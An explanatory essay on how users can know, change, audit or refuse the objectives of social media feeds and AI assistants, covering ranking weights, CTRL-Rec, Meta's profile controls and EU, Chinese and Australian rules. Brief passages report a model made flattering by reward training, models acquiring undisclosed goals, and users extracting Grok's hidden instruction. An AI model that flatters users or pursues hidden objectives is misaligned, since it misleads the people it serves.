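# Whether users can control and audit the goals of AI systems that supply information

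## What these systems pursue and what it would mean for them to answer to users

An AI information system is software that selects, ranks or writes information for a person. The term covers social media feeds, which pick and order posts; search engines, which order web pages and now often write a summary above them; and AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which write answers. The company that builds or runs the system is its provider. Every system has an objective, which is the result its provider built or trained it to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down.

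Systems that supply information have to select it, because far more exists than anyone could read. Even a feed in date order follows rules about what to include, so having an objective is not a fault in itself. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) argue in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* that what matters is which signals a system maximizes and whose interests it serves. Whether users can influence or check these depends first on where the objective is located.

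### The objective of a feed

A feed works in stages. On X, formerly Twitter, software gathers a few thousand candidate posts for a request and about 35 of them reach the screen, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the platform's public code. In between, every candidate gets a score for that particular user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the usual score as a weighted sum:

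score(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,i)

Here u is the user and i is the item, such as a post. Each fₖ(u,i) is one signal about that pair, typically the estimated probability that the user will react to the item in a certain way, such as liking it or replying to it. The ranking weight wₖ sets how much signal k counts, and Σₖ means adding up all the signals after multiplying each by its weight. A few signals don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules. Some weights are negative, so a high chance of a mute or a block lowers the score.

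The probabilities come from models trained on past behaviour. People at the company choose the weights, typically, as Carroll and colleagues note, by A/B test, in which they show different versions of the feed to different groups of users and compare the results. Choosing weights this way also requires deciding which result counts as an improvement.

A small example shows how much the order of posts in a feed depends on the weights. Suppose a feed must order two posts for one user, an angry post and an explainer. The user is more likely to like the explainer but more likely to reply to the angry post. The weight on a like is 1.

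| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Explainer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

With a reply weight of 10, the angry post scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.85 and the explainer scores 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.40, so the angry post ranks first. If the reply weight is cut to 2 and the user, posts and predictions stay the same, the scores become 0.21 and 0.24, and the explainer ranks first. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.5.

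On most platforms, users never see the weights. X is the exception, though it has not always published them. When Twitter released its code in 2023, it became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes and replies (Narayanan, 2023, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute). The company had to publish the formula separately because it adjusted the numbers so often that it kept them outside the code. A new release in January 2026 left the weights out (VentureBeat, *X open sources its algorithm*), but X published them in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A reply therefore counts ten times as much as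 a like, the same ratio as in the example.

These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past reactions. JOPR rebuts a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing the weight on a report by the weight on a like. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to have any effect. Similarly, if a typical post had a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, X's weights would make the two contribute equally.

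According to the same walk-through, X then multiplies the summed score by 0.625 for an author's second post and by 0.75 for a post from an account the user does not follow, and it may rearrange ranked posts so that advertisements sit next to suitable content. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like was 0.708 by December 2026 and that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" was 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. Mick also found that the public code lacked a switch governing a new rule on reply-seeking posts, and so could not confirm that the rule was in force. Users can now learn a good deal about what X's feed optimizes, but they need a date for each figure because the weights change.

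### The objective of an assistant

An assistant has no comparable formula. What it tends to produce depends on several layers, which different teams or even different companies may control.

The deepest layer is training. Developers first train a language model to predict text. People or other models then grade its answers, and the grades serve as rewards in further training, which makes the kinds of answer that earn high grades more likely. The model's effective objective is whatever earns high grades, which may not be what the developers hoped to reward. If graders prefer to hear that they are right, training yields a model that agrees with people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model conspicuously flattering, and later said that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Training spreads the result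 over billions of numerical parameters, none of which is marked as producing flattery. Models can also pick up objectives in training that nobody chose or disclosed.

In addition to setting training rewards, providers write rules for how the model should behave, such as when it should refuse and how it should treat contested political questions. Developers use these rules to shape and test the model. Some providers publish them as a specification, which also sets out whose instructions the model should follow when the provider, a business customer and the user disagree. A specification records what the provider intends, but the model may not behave accordingly.

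A provider, or a business that builds a product on someone else's model, can begin every conversation with instructions on what role the model should play, what it should promote and what it should avoid. The same model can therefore serve as a tutor in one product and a sales assistant in another. Users normally don't see these instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee.

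Some assistants now also carry advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier, and by August it had extended them to Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that the ads do not change the answers, a principle it calls "answer independence". The company selects an ad by matching it with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads, then labels it as sponsored and sets it apart from the answer. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. The principle amounts to a claim that information passes from the conversation to the ad system but not back. Users can see the label, but they cannot tell from the screen whether the ads influence the answers.

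### Why provider and user can want different things

Providers and users often want the same thing, since people stop using feeds that bore them and assistants that get things wrong. Their interests diverge because of how providers earn money and what providers can measure.

Advertisers pay for attention, so a provider funded by advertising gains when people stay longer and come back more often, even if they later regret the time. The provider also receives clicks and replies within seconds, whereas nobody records whether an article left its reader better informed. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, says platforms use engagement as a stand-in for interest because it is easy to measure.

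That study offers some of the best evidence that engagement is a poor stand-in for what users want. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, then compared the posts in each person's "Following" feed with those X's algorithm chose for their "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with, which the ranking treats as a sign that they want more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that self-described Democrats got more of this material, for reasons that remain unclear.

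In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted a feed to favour, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. This is a milder result than the X study's, which found that engagement ranking worked against people's stated values. Either result is enough to establish a gap between what users say they want and what the provider's formula delivers, but neither shows which of the two deserves more weight. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) were aware of this gap and distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content an ideal feed would put first.

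Advertising pressure is newer for AI assistants. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that many in the industry had long thought advertising inevitable because frontier models cost so much to run. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, from tens of thousands of advertisers. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100M in six weeks* argues that every platform with advertisers eventually comes under pressure to show more ads and lengthen visits. It doubts whether OpenAI's commitment that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" will withstand revenue targets.

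Subscriptions remove the advertiser but don't fully align the provider's interests with the user's. A provider profits most from flat-fee subscribers who renew every month and use little computing power. That gives it a reason to make the product pleasant and hard to leave, and perhaps to answer with a cheaper model than the question needs. Unlike advertising, a flat fee gives the provider no reason to prolong conversations for their own sake.

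### Why one feed or one answer tells a user so little

A user who sees the angry post ranked first cannot tell how much weight the system gives to replies. Even someone who knew both posts' probabilities exactly could conclude only that a reply counts for more than 2.5 times as much as a like, because weights of 3 and 30 would produce the same order. Users don't know the probabilities either. The angry post may rank first because replies weigh heavily, because the model has learned that this user enjoys arguments, or because a friend wrote it. X also occasionally raises a post from a small account to around sixteenth place to find out how people respond to it. The published code does not show why a particular post was ranked where it was. Narayanan observed of the 2023 release that Twitter could not disclose its trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run them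 to learn why a given tweet reached a given person.

An assistant's answer is even harder to interpret, because the user doesn't see the alternatives. If it recommends a hotel, that may be because the hotel is the best choice, because graders favoured confident recommendations during training, or because a hidden instruction names a partner chain. The answer can read the same in each case. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing many answers across users, wordings and products built on the same model, and a person looking for a hotel has neither the time nor the access to do that.

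### Four things that accountability to users can mean

*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) treats accountability as a relationship in which one party answers to another for certain outcomes, keeps records that allow the other to judge, and bears consequences. On this account, the creators and operators of software are accountable, rather than the software. The chapter opens with the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 to a software error that programmers, testers and managers could each have caught. Each group had looked only at its own part, and the inquiry held no individual or team directly responsible. When an assistant with four layers and several owners fails, there is a similar risk that nobody will be held responsible.

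Calls for accountability to users run together four different demands.

One demand users can make is to know a system's objective, whether that is set by weights, written rules or hidden instructions. X's published weights meet part of this demand.

A system can also answer to users by letting them change its objective. Harambam and Makhortykh (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, define user control as having direct effects on recommendations, and sort controls by where they act. Input controls, such as a list of favourite topics, change what the system knows about the user. Process controls change the weights in the scoring formula or swap the algorithm, and output controls reorder a finished list. Only process controls change the objective, though a provider can also add a user's written request to the score as another signal. One of the 21 Dutch news readers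 who discussed a prototype with the researchers expected such controls to give only an illusion of influence, while the same data-gathering business model continued behind them.

A third demand is to check the objective, that is, to find out whether the system does what its provider says it does. This requires evidence from outside the provider's own account, usually from an audit, in which someone other than the system's makers examines it against a stated question or standard.

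The last is to have a remedy when something has gone wrong, such as a correction, compensation or a penalty for the provider.

Knowing a system's objective, checking it, obtaining a remedy and having the power to change the objective can each exist without the others. An X user in the autumn of 2026 could read the weights but could not set them. A ChatGPT user can dismiss ads, delete the data behind them, or turn ads off on the free tier by accepting fewer daily messages, but cannot learn from these settings how training shaped the answers. A court could award compensation to people who never learned what the system optimized. In Kroll's terms, knowledge, checking and remedy are parts of answerability, while the power to change an objective is closer to ownership of it. A provider might use that power as an excuse, since a user who chose the settings looks partly responsible for the result.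 The chapter also distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are right. An auditor with good access can answer the first question, but the second is a dispute about values that access cannot settle.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or hides relevant facts from them, and steers them toward ends they would not endorse on reflection. Manipulative design means building a product so that it has this effect. Persuasion gives a person reasons or true information that they can examine and reject, and it can still succeed when they know who is trying to influence them and why. A provider can have different interests from the user without manipulating them. For example, a shop that displays its prices wants the customer's money but hides nothing.

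In the hotel example, an assistant that gives the price and location and discloses that the hotel paid to be recommended is trying to persuade. If it hides the payment, and the traveller would have chosen differently had they known, the same recommendation is manipulative. A useful test is whether the influence would still work under full disclosure.

The definition has two parts, the means and the end, and some cases satisfy only one. An exercise app that plays on a user's dread of breaking a streak exploits a weakness, but many users would endorse the result. A clearly labelled advertisement uses no trick but may lead to a purchase the buyer regrets. Neither meets the definition, although some philosophers would count the app as manipulative on its means alone. Feeds are harder to classify. When a high weight on replies fills a page with posts that enrage the reader, the design works through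 a weakness, even if nobody at the company set out to make people angry. Whether it is manipulative then depends on whether this reader, thinking it over, would want such a page. Researchers cannot observe that judgement directly, so they have to infer it from surveys, experiments or what people choose when given options.

### Five answers

Some argue that users should set the goals themselves, through settings or written requests that feed into the ranking or direct the assistant. Others stress that people should be able to turn a system off or replace the provider's ranking with someone else's. Supporters of auditing reply that users cannot inspect these systems alone, and want independent examiners to do it for them. A fourth group wants the law to prohibit some goals regardless of what users choose or auditors report. A fifth relies on the market, expecting informed users to leave manipulative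 products and providers to reform to keep those users. The five groups disagree about whether controls work and people use them, which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, whether anyone can verify what a system optimizes, and whether informed demand reduces manipulative design.

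## The view that users should set the goals themselves

The argument for letting users set a system's goals starts from the claim that behaviour reveals little about what people want. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads about the illness, watches explainer videos and opens headlines about new treatments. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness because of that activity. In Trattner's words, "a trace is not an explanation". People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

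*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) measures a version of this problem at Meta, where a system infers people's interests from their activity and shows them the resulting list. Of the entries that users rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without caring about them and 29% reflected interests that had already passed. But users rated about 88.5% of entries accurate, so behaviour seems a decent guide to topics. It is a poorer guide to what a person wants within a topic. If the angry post and the explainer are both about housing policy, "housing policy" would be an accurate entry even for a reader who wants only the explainer.

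For years, users usually corrected a feed by pressing a button. Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" to posts in 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Each tap only temporarily changed the ranking score of that post and similar ones, according to a Meta explanation quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. When a user taps "Not interested" on Instagram, it stops showing posts from that author and tries to demote similar content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. A tap conveys so little information that the company has to decide what it means. For example, a user who likes the author but is tired of the subject cannot express that with the button.

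Language models remove part of this limit because they can interpret requests that no menu designer anticipated. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of asking for respectful posts from a different perspective and asking to hide political content after 8 pm. Language models can also make ranking systems easier for users to understand. These systems represent posts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together, and people cannot identify an interest from such a list. An essay from Instagram in the Civic Tech Field Guide argues that language models can now describe clusters of content in ordinary words, so that people can see what the system has inferred and tell it what they want.

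Some supporters care less about accuracy than about who decides. *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that platforms often design one ranking for everybody with little input from users, which marginalizes people who do not fit the platform's norms. This objection would apply even if the platform guessed correctly what users wanted, because the company would still be making the decision.

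### How a written request enters a feed's score

Carroll and colleagues designed their method, CTRL-Rec, to fit a written request into the weighted sum that feeds already use. It adds one signal, v(u,i,r), which estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given the request r:

score(u,i,r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,i) + w_control · v(u,i,r)

The difficulty lies in computing v. A language model can read a request and a post and rate how well they match, but a platform would have to repeat this for every item each time someone typed a request, and large platforms hold billions of items. CTRL-Rec therefore uses the language model's ratings only in training. The researchers collected ratings for many combinations of request and item, then trained two embedding models to reproduce them, a procedure called distillation:

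v(u,i,r) ≈ f(u,r)ᵀ g(i)

The model f turns the user and the request into one list of numbers, and g turns the item into another list of the same length. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is high when the lists are closely aligned. The platform can compute g(i) for every item in advance, so when a user types a request, it only has to run f once and compare the result with the stored lists. This is fast enough to update a feed in real time.

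This speed also lets a request help choose the candidate posts, whereas slower methods can only reorder posts that the ordinary system has already picked. If those posts include no long history videos, asking for them achieves little.

The training examples came from MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. One language model wrote requests that MovieLens users might make, and another scored how well randomly chosen films met them, which gave 220,000 examples. The v in the formula is therefore a model's interpretation of the user's words, and on a real platform the provider would choose that model.

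The user from the earlier example, whose feed gives a reply a weight of 10, might ask for posts that explain the news without making them angry. The angry post scores 0.1 for how well it fits this request, and the explainer scores 0.9.

| w_control | Angry post | Explainer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | Angry post |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.67 | Angry post |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.30 | Explainer |

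The posts tie when 0.85 + 0.1w = 0.40 + 0.9w, which gives w = 0.5625, so the order changes only above that value. A provider that set the weight at 0.3 could truthfully announce that written requests influence the ranking, even though this user would still see the same post on top. The weight's effect also depends on the other weights. If the provider doubled the weights on likes and replies, the tie would move to w = 1.125, and a user who watched only w_control would not notice that the request had lost half its relative influence.

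Whoever sets w_control relative to the other weights therefore decides whether users have real control. Carroll and colleagues expect the platform to tune it, but note that a platform could easily let users tune it instead. An A/B test that measured only engagement would favour whichever value of w_control produced the most engagement.

### What the tests of CTRL-Rec found

To test how far requests can move a set of recommendations, Carroll and colleagues paired MovieLens users at random and tried to turn one user's top ten films into the other's. They first applied the best combination of genre and decade filters their search found, then measured the remaining distance between the average embeddings of the two lists. A language model then simulated the user, comparing the current list with the target and writing a new request up to three times. The requests reduced the remaining distance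 by up to about 45% for pairs with very different tastes and by about 30% for similar pairs. The simulated user could see the target list while writing, so the result shows what well-aimed requests can do, and a person with only a vague idea of what they want might achieve less.

The researchers also recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and another eight using the filters plus written requests. The first four rows below are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

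| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The small differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" could be due to chance. By far the largest gain was in expressing preferences, as we would expect if the case for language is right. One participant knew the "vibe" of the film they wanted but could not place it in a genre.

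Carroll and colleagues conclude that users gained control without a loss of engagement. But a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest loss, and a tap on "Interested" during a short session is a weak measure of the long-term viewing that earns a commercial feed its revenue. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them from the researchers' own circles. The researchers also set w_control, at 0.995, and had no advertising revenue to lose. That value is not comparable with the 0.56 in the example, because they combined each film's positions in two rankings instead of adding raw scores.

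### Profiles that users can read and edit

A written request helps only people who think of making one, whereas an editable profile shows people what the system has already inferred and lets them correct it. Guo and colleagues set two conditions for such a profile. The first is that it be legible, meaning that its entries are in ordinary language and let people assess whether the system's inferences match their interests. The second is that edits be consequential, meaning that the system keeps them and acts on them, so that they measurably change what the person later sees. A profile could meet only the first condition, since a company can show people an accurate list that has no effect on their feed.

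The 88.5% accuracy figure, from 7,261 ratings by 393 users, is the researchers' measure of legibility. It covers only the entries on the list, not the interests missing from it. To keep mistakes off the list, the system drops an inferred interest unless at least three of the user's past actions support it. The researchers tested this rule by comparing the list with a reference profile written by a language model. The rule raised the share of correct entries from 69.9% to 77.4% but cut the share of reference interests on the list from 46.2% to 28.7%. Guo and colleagues do not claim to expose everything the recommender has learned, and users can correct only the part that Meta describes in words.

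Guo and colleagues studied Instagram users who declared new interests and then watched more than ten videos. On average, 79.6% of a user's new interests were followed by at least one matching video later the same day. The recommender would have shown videos on some of these topics anyway, so the researchers ran a randomized experiment that switched off parts of the control for some users. Switching off all of it reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. In the order in which the researchers removed the parts, searching for candidate videos that matched the declared interest accounted for 13.7 points, reserved places near the top of the feed for 11.1, and extra weight in the ranking for 8.7. The ranking weight, the only part used in the two-post example, thus accounted for about a quarter of the effect. A provider can weaken a user's request by changing any of these parts.

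One matching video in a day is a low bar. On a broader measure, matching content made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest. It is harder to judge how well users can remove a topic. With an improved filter, the share of removed topics that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24% lower at four weeks than with the existing filter. These are relative reductions, so they show that removed topics come back but not how often.

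Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. They also skipped matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. A provider would therefore have a reason to strengthen the control if it judged it by likes, but to weaken it if it judged it by viewing time. All these figures come from Meta staff measuring their employer's product.

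In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested editable profiles at two universities, using systems that rank films from a short written description of a person's taste. They added a sentence to the description asking for more or less of one tag. The tags were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", and the researchers tested each with ten users. They compared the rankings of 100 films, half of which fitted the tag, before and after the edit. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen film that fits the tag ranks above a randomly chosen one that does not, which is 0.5 in a random order.

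Asking for more raised this chance by 0.048 on average, and asking for less lowered it by 0.027. Asking for more moved the ranking in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 tags, and asking for less did so for 76. These shifts are reliable across many cases but may be too small for one person to notice.

The ranking method made a large difference. When a general-purpose embedding model ranked the films, asking for less of a topic produced more of it, raising the measure by 0.047. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, moves the profile's embedding closer to films about that topic. CTRL-Rec also ranks by embeddings, but its developers trained them on ratings of whole requests, including requests to filter things out, which should reduce the problem.

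Requests about genres had a stronger effect than requests about content warnings, and a request to avoid films in which the dog dies had almost no effect. When the researchers stated in each film's description whether the tag applied, the average effect of asking for less grew about sixfold, so much of the weakness came from missing facts about the films. The language model in these tests had only 8 billion parameters and no special training for the task, so current systems probably do better. Zhou and colleagues also left out 53 warnings because the model too often refused or misread the request. Many of these concerned prejudice, graphic imagery or mental health, which some people have strong reasons to avoid.

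### What the platforms accept

Instagram opened Your Algorithm to all its users in the United States in December 2025, after a limited test that began in October. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes a panel where people can add or remove interest categories and watch sample videos for each. Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* that Meta extended the feature to Instagram's Feed and Explore pages in June 2026 and to Facebook in October. On Facebook, users can also type free text into a chatbot prompt. When a user taps "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.

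Threads, Meta's text-based network, has two such controls. With Dear Algo, a user writes a public post addressed to the algorithm, and others can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds. Your Algo, launched on June 16, 2026, lets users make requests privately, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*. TikTok's Manage Topics lets people choose to see more or less of broad subjects, and the app also has keyword filters.

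These requests last for different lengths of time. A Dear Algo request runs for three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, which suits Meta's examples of following a live basketball game or avoiding talk of a television show the user has not yet watched. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. In the system that Guo and colleagues describe, only the boost is temporary, and the entry stays in the profile until the user changes it. The boost gives new topics a chance to be shown while the recommender has little behaviour to learn from. The user's reactions then feed into the ordinary predictions, and the system may search for the topic again if it stops appearing.

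A user's request adds to the existing ranking but does not replace it. Meta combines users' instructions with its other signals, and TikTok tells users that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely, as Trattner reports. Threads' Dear Algo feature likewise works alongside the app's usual recommendation system.

The controls also accept only some kinds of goal. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as an interest and soon saw a clip with that tag, although it showed freestyle skiing. When the reporter added "ads" to the list of things to see less of, Instagram returned an error. Your Algorithm and Manage Topics mostly let users choose what a feed is about. The provider still decides how much a reply counts, how many advertisements appear and how long a session lasts. Zhou and colleagues say their tests did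 not cover a request not to encourage more than two films a week. Such a limit would apply to the whole feed, so a score for how well one item fits a request cannot express it.

### Whether a correction should bind

Trattner objects to treating a deliberate correction as one more signal, arguing that telling a system its conclusion is wrong is different from training a profile through behaviour. Someone may want a feed to keep learning new interests and still expect it not to restore one they have rejected. If a person pauses a topic for a month, reading one related article should not end the pause without notice.

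If w_control is 1 in the two-post example, the explainer scores 1.30 and ranks first. Then a new angry post arrives with the same 0.05 chance of a like and the same poor fit of 0.1, but a 0.15 chance of a reply. It scores 0.05 + 1.50 + 0.10 = 1.65 and ranks first instead. Under a weighted sum, enough predicted engagement can outweigh a request at any fixed weight. A rule that excludes every post with a fit below 0.5 would keep the new post out, whatever its chance of a reply. Carroll and colleagues mention such threshold filters as an alternative to their sum, so Trattner's demand is technically feasible.

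Trattner argues that platforms should keep a pause or removal in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. They should also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and explain what they will show instead. A milder "show less" option could remain adaptive, as long as users know that when they choose it.

A binding rule makes classification errors more serious. A system that tags skiing as snowboarding would apply a ban on snowboarding to skiing videos too. Someone who excludes disaster videos may also miss news they need. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and wants the interface to show how the system has interpreted a request, so that the user can correct it. The exclusion would apply only to unsolicited recommendations, not to search or to accounts the user has chosen to follow. With those limits,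 the proposal looks reasonable for topics, where the user can see what the rule removes. It would be riskier for a vague wish such as "nothing upsetting", because the user could not easily tell what had disappeared.

Meta gives users partial control over their recommendations. Guo and colleagues store the topics a user removes separately from the system's inferences, and later inferences cannot overwrite those removals. The correction therefore stays in the user's profile, but removed topics can still reappear in recommendations.

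### Whose instructions an assistant follows

Assistants already accept goals in the user's own words, since every prompt states one. But the user's control is limited because the provider's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, and then the user's instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both set out this kind of order.

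OpenAI's version puts certain rules at the top that nobody else can override. Rules that OpenAI can vary between products come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that a developer or user may change. Web pages and files that the model reads have no authority by default. If a hotel's website contains a line telling assistants to recommend the hotel, the model should treat that line as part of the page and not as an order.

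The ranking matters when instructions conflict. Suppose a travel company tells its assistant to recommend only partner hotels. A user can ask for a room under a certain price, near the station, with the drawbacks listed first, and the assistant should comply because the company's instruction does not cover those points. If the user asks for the best hotel in the city, whether or not it is a partner, the company's instruction, which the user cannot see, takes priority.

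Anthropic also limits businesses, which may restrict or adjust what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it is serving. Whatever a business's instructions, Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The user in the hotel example could then learn that the assistant will not compare all hotels, even if it does not reveal why.

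Within these bounds, users can set the language, length and tone of answers, ask for the case against their own view, and in many products save instructions that apply to every conversation. They cannot lift the provider's prohibitions, cancel a restriction that a business has imposed, or change the rewards that shaped the model in training. A user can legitimately ask an assistant to stop flattering them, but if training rewarded flattery, the instruction can only counter the model's tendency to flatter, not remove it.

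An instruction to an assistant therefore gives a user more control than a request to a feed, at least on paper. An assistant should follow the instruction unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it, whereas a feed weighs the request in a sum where predicted engagement can gradually outweigh it.

How much priority a person's instructions get also depends on how they access the model. A developer who pays for direct access can write the instructions that apply to an app's ordinary users. Someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can replace those instructions entirely and, with enough skill and computing power, retrain the model. Most people use assistants through finished products, where the provider and sometimes another business have already written instructions that take priority over theirs.

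## The view that users should be able to refuse or replace the system

The controls on Instagram, Threads and TikTok adjust a ranking that the provider runs, and the provider can change or withdraw those controls. A user who dislikes this can leave, but usually loses touch with the people on the network. Supporters of a right of exit want users to be able to keep their contacts while switching off the provider's ranking or replacing it with someone else's.

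The economist Albert Hirschman made the general argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers can complain to a firm or leave it, and the firm has more reason to heed complaints from those who can credibly threaten to leave. A user who asks Meta to show less politics is complaining in this sense, and Meta would have more reason to comply if that user could have a competitor rank their feed the next day.

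### Switching off in the European Union and China

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates feeds in two main articles. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain in plain language in their terms which criteria matter most in deciding what people see, and why. Platforms do not have to disclose the weight given to each criterion. If a platform offers more than one way of ordering content, users must be able to switch at any time, using a function they can reach "directly and easily" from the section where the content is ordered.

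Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits.

Removing the profile can leave the objective in place. Suppose a platform stops predicting how each user will react to the angry post and the explainer, and instead uses the average reactions of all its users. If those averages match the earlier figures and a reply still has a weight of 10, the angry post still ranks first, with 0.85 to the explainer's 0.40. The feed favors arguments as much as before, without profiling anyone. Article 38 does not specify what should replace the profile. Some platforms responded with a date-ordered feed of followed accounts, while TikTok offered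 videos popular in the user's area and worldwide.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on March 1, 2022, in some ways go further than Article 38 of the DSA. Article 17 requires services to offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation, and the provider chooses which to offer. If a user switches recommendation off, the service must stop it immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels the system uses to describe them, which Article 38 does not require. The Chinese rules apply to services of any size. They also require providers to promote "mainstream values", and users cannot opt out of that requirement.

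### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026. In September, the Prime Minister of Australia's press release *My feed, My Way* (2026) had presented the government's plan to let users choose their default feed. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose. People over 16 could have a feed with personalised recommendations or one that shows only the friends and creators they follow. The default matters because many apps already have a "Following" tab but open on recommendations at every visit. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "genuine and enduring choice", as reported in Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

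The vote did not itself add a feed choice to any app. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lets the minister order specified services to provide specified "user empowerment tools", but it does not mention the feed choice by name. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) likewise describes the vote as giving the minister powers on which the department has consulted. Under the draft, this part of the law would start 12 months after royal assent, and the communications minister announced a 12-month transition after the vote, so platforms are unlikely to have to offer the choice before late 2027.

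| | Who must offer a choice | What users can refuse | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Services that use recommendation algorithms | Targeting by personal characteristics, or algorithmic recommendation altogether, as the provider decides | March 2022 |
| European Union | Very large platforms and search engines | Profiling, in each recommender system | August 2023 for the first services |
| Australia | Services that the minister specifies | Personalised recommendations in the default feed | Probably late 2027 |

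The effect of the Australian choice will depend on the minister's rules. GeekRadar points out that limiting a feed to followed accounts does not settle how the service orders the posts. If the user follows the accounts behind both the angry post and the explainer, a platform could keep its reply weight of 10 and still put the angry post first. The rules could prevent this, since the draft lets the minister define a tool by the amount or kind of control it gives over a design feature. That wording seems broad enough to cover a setting for how much replies count, but it would also allow the minister to require very little.

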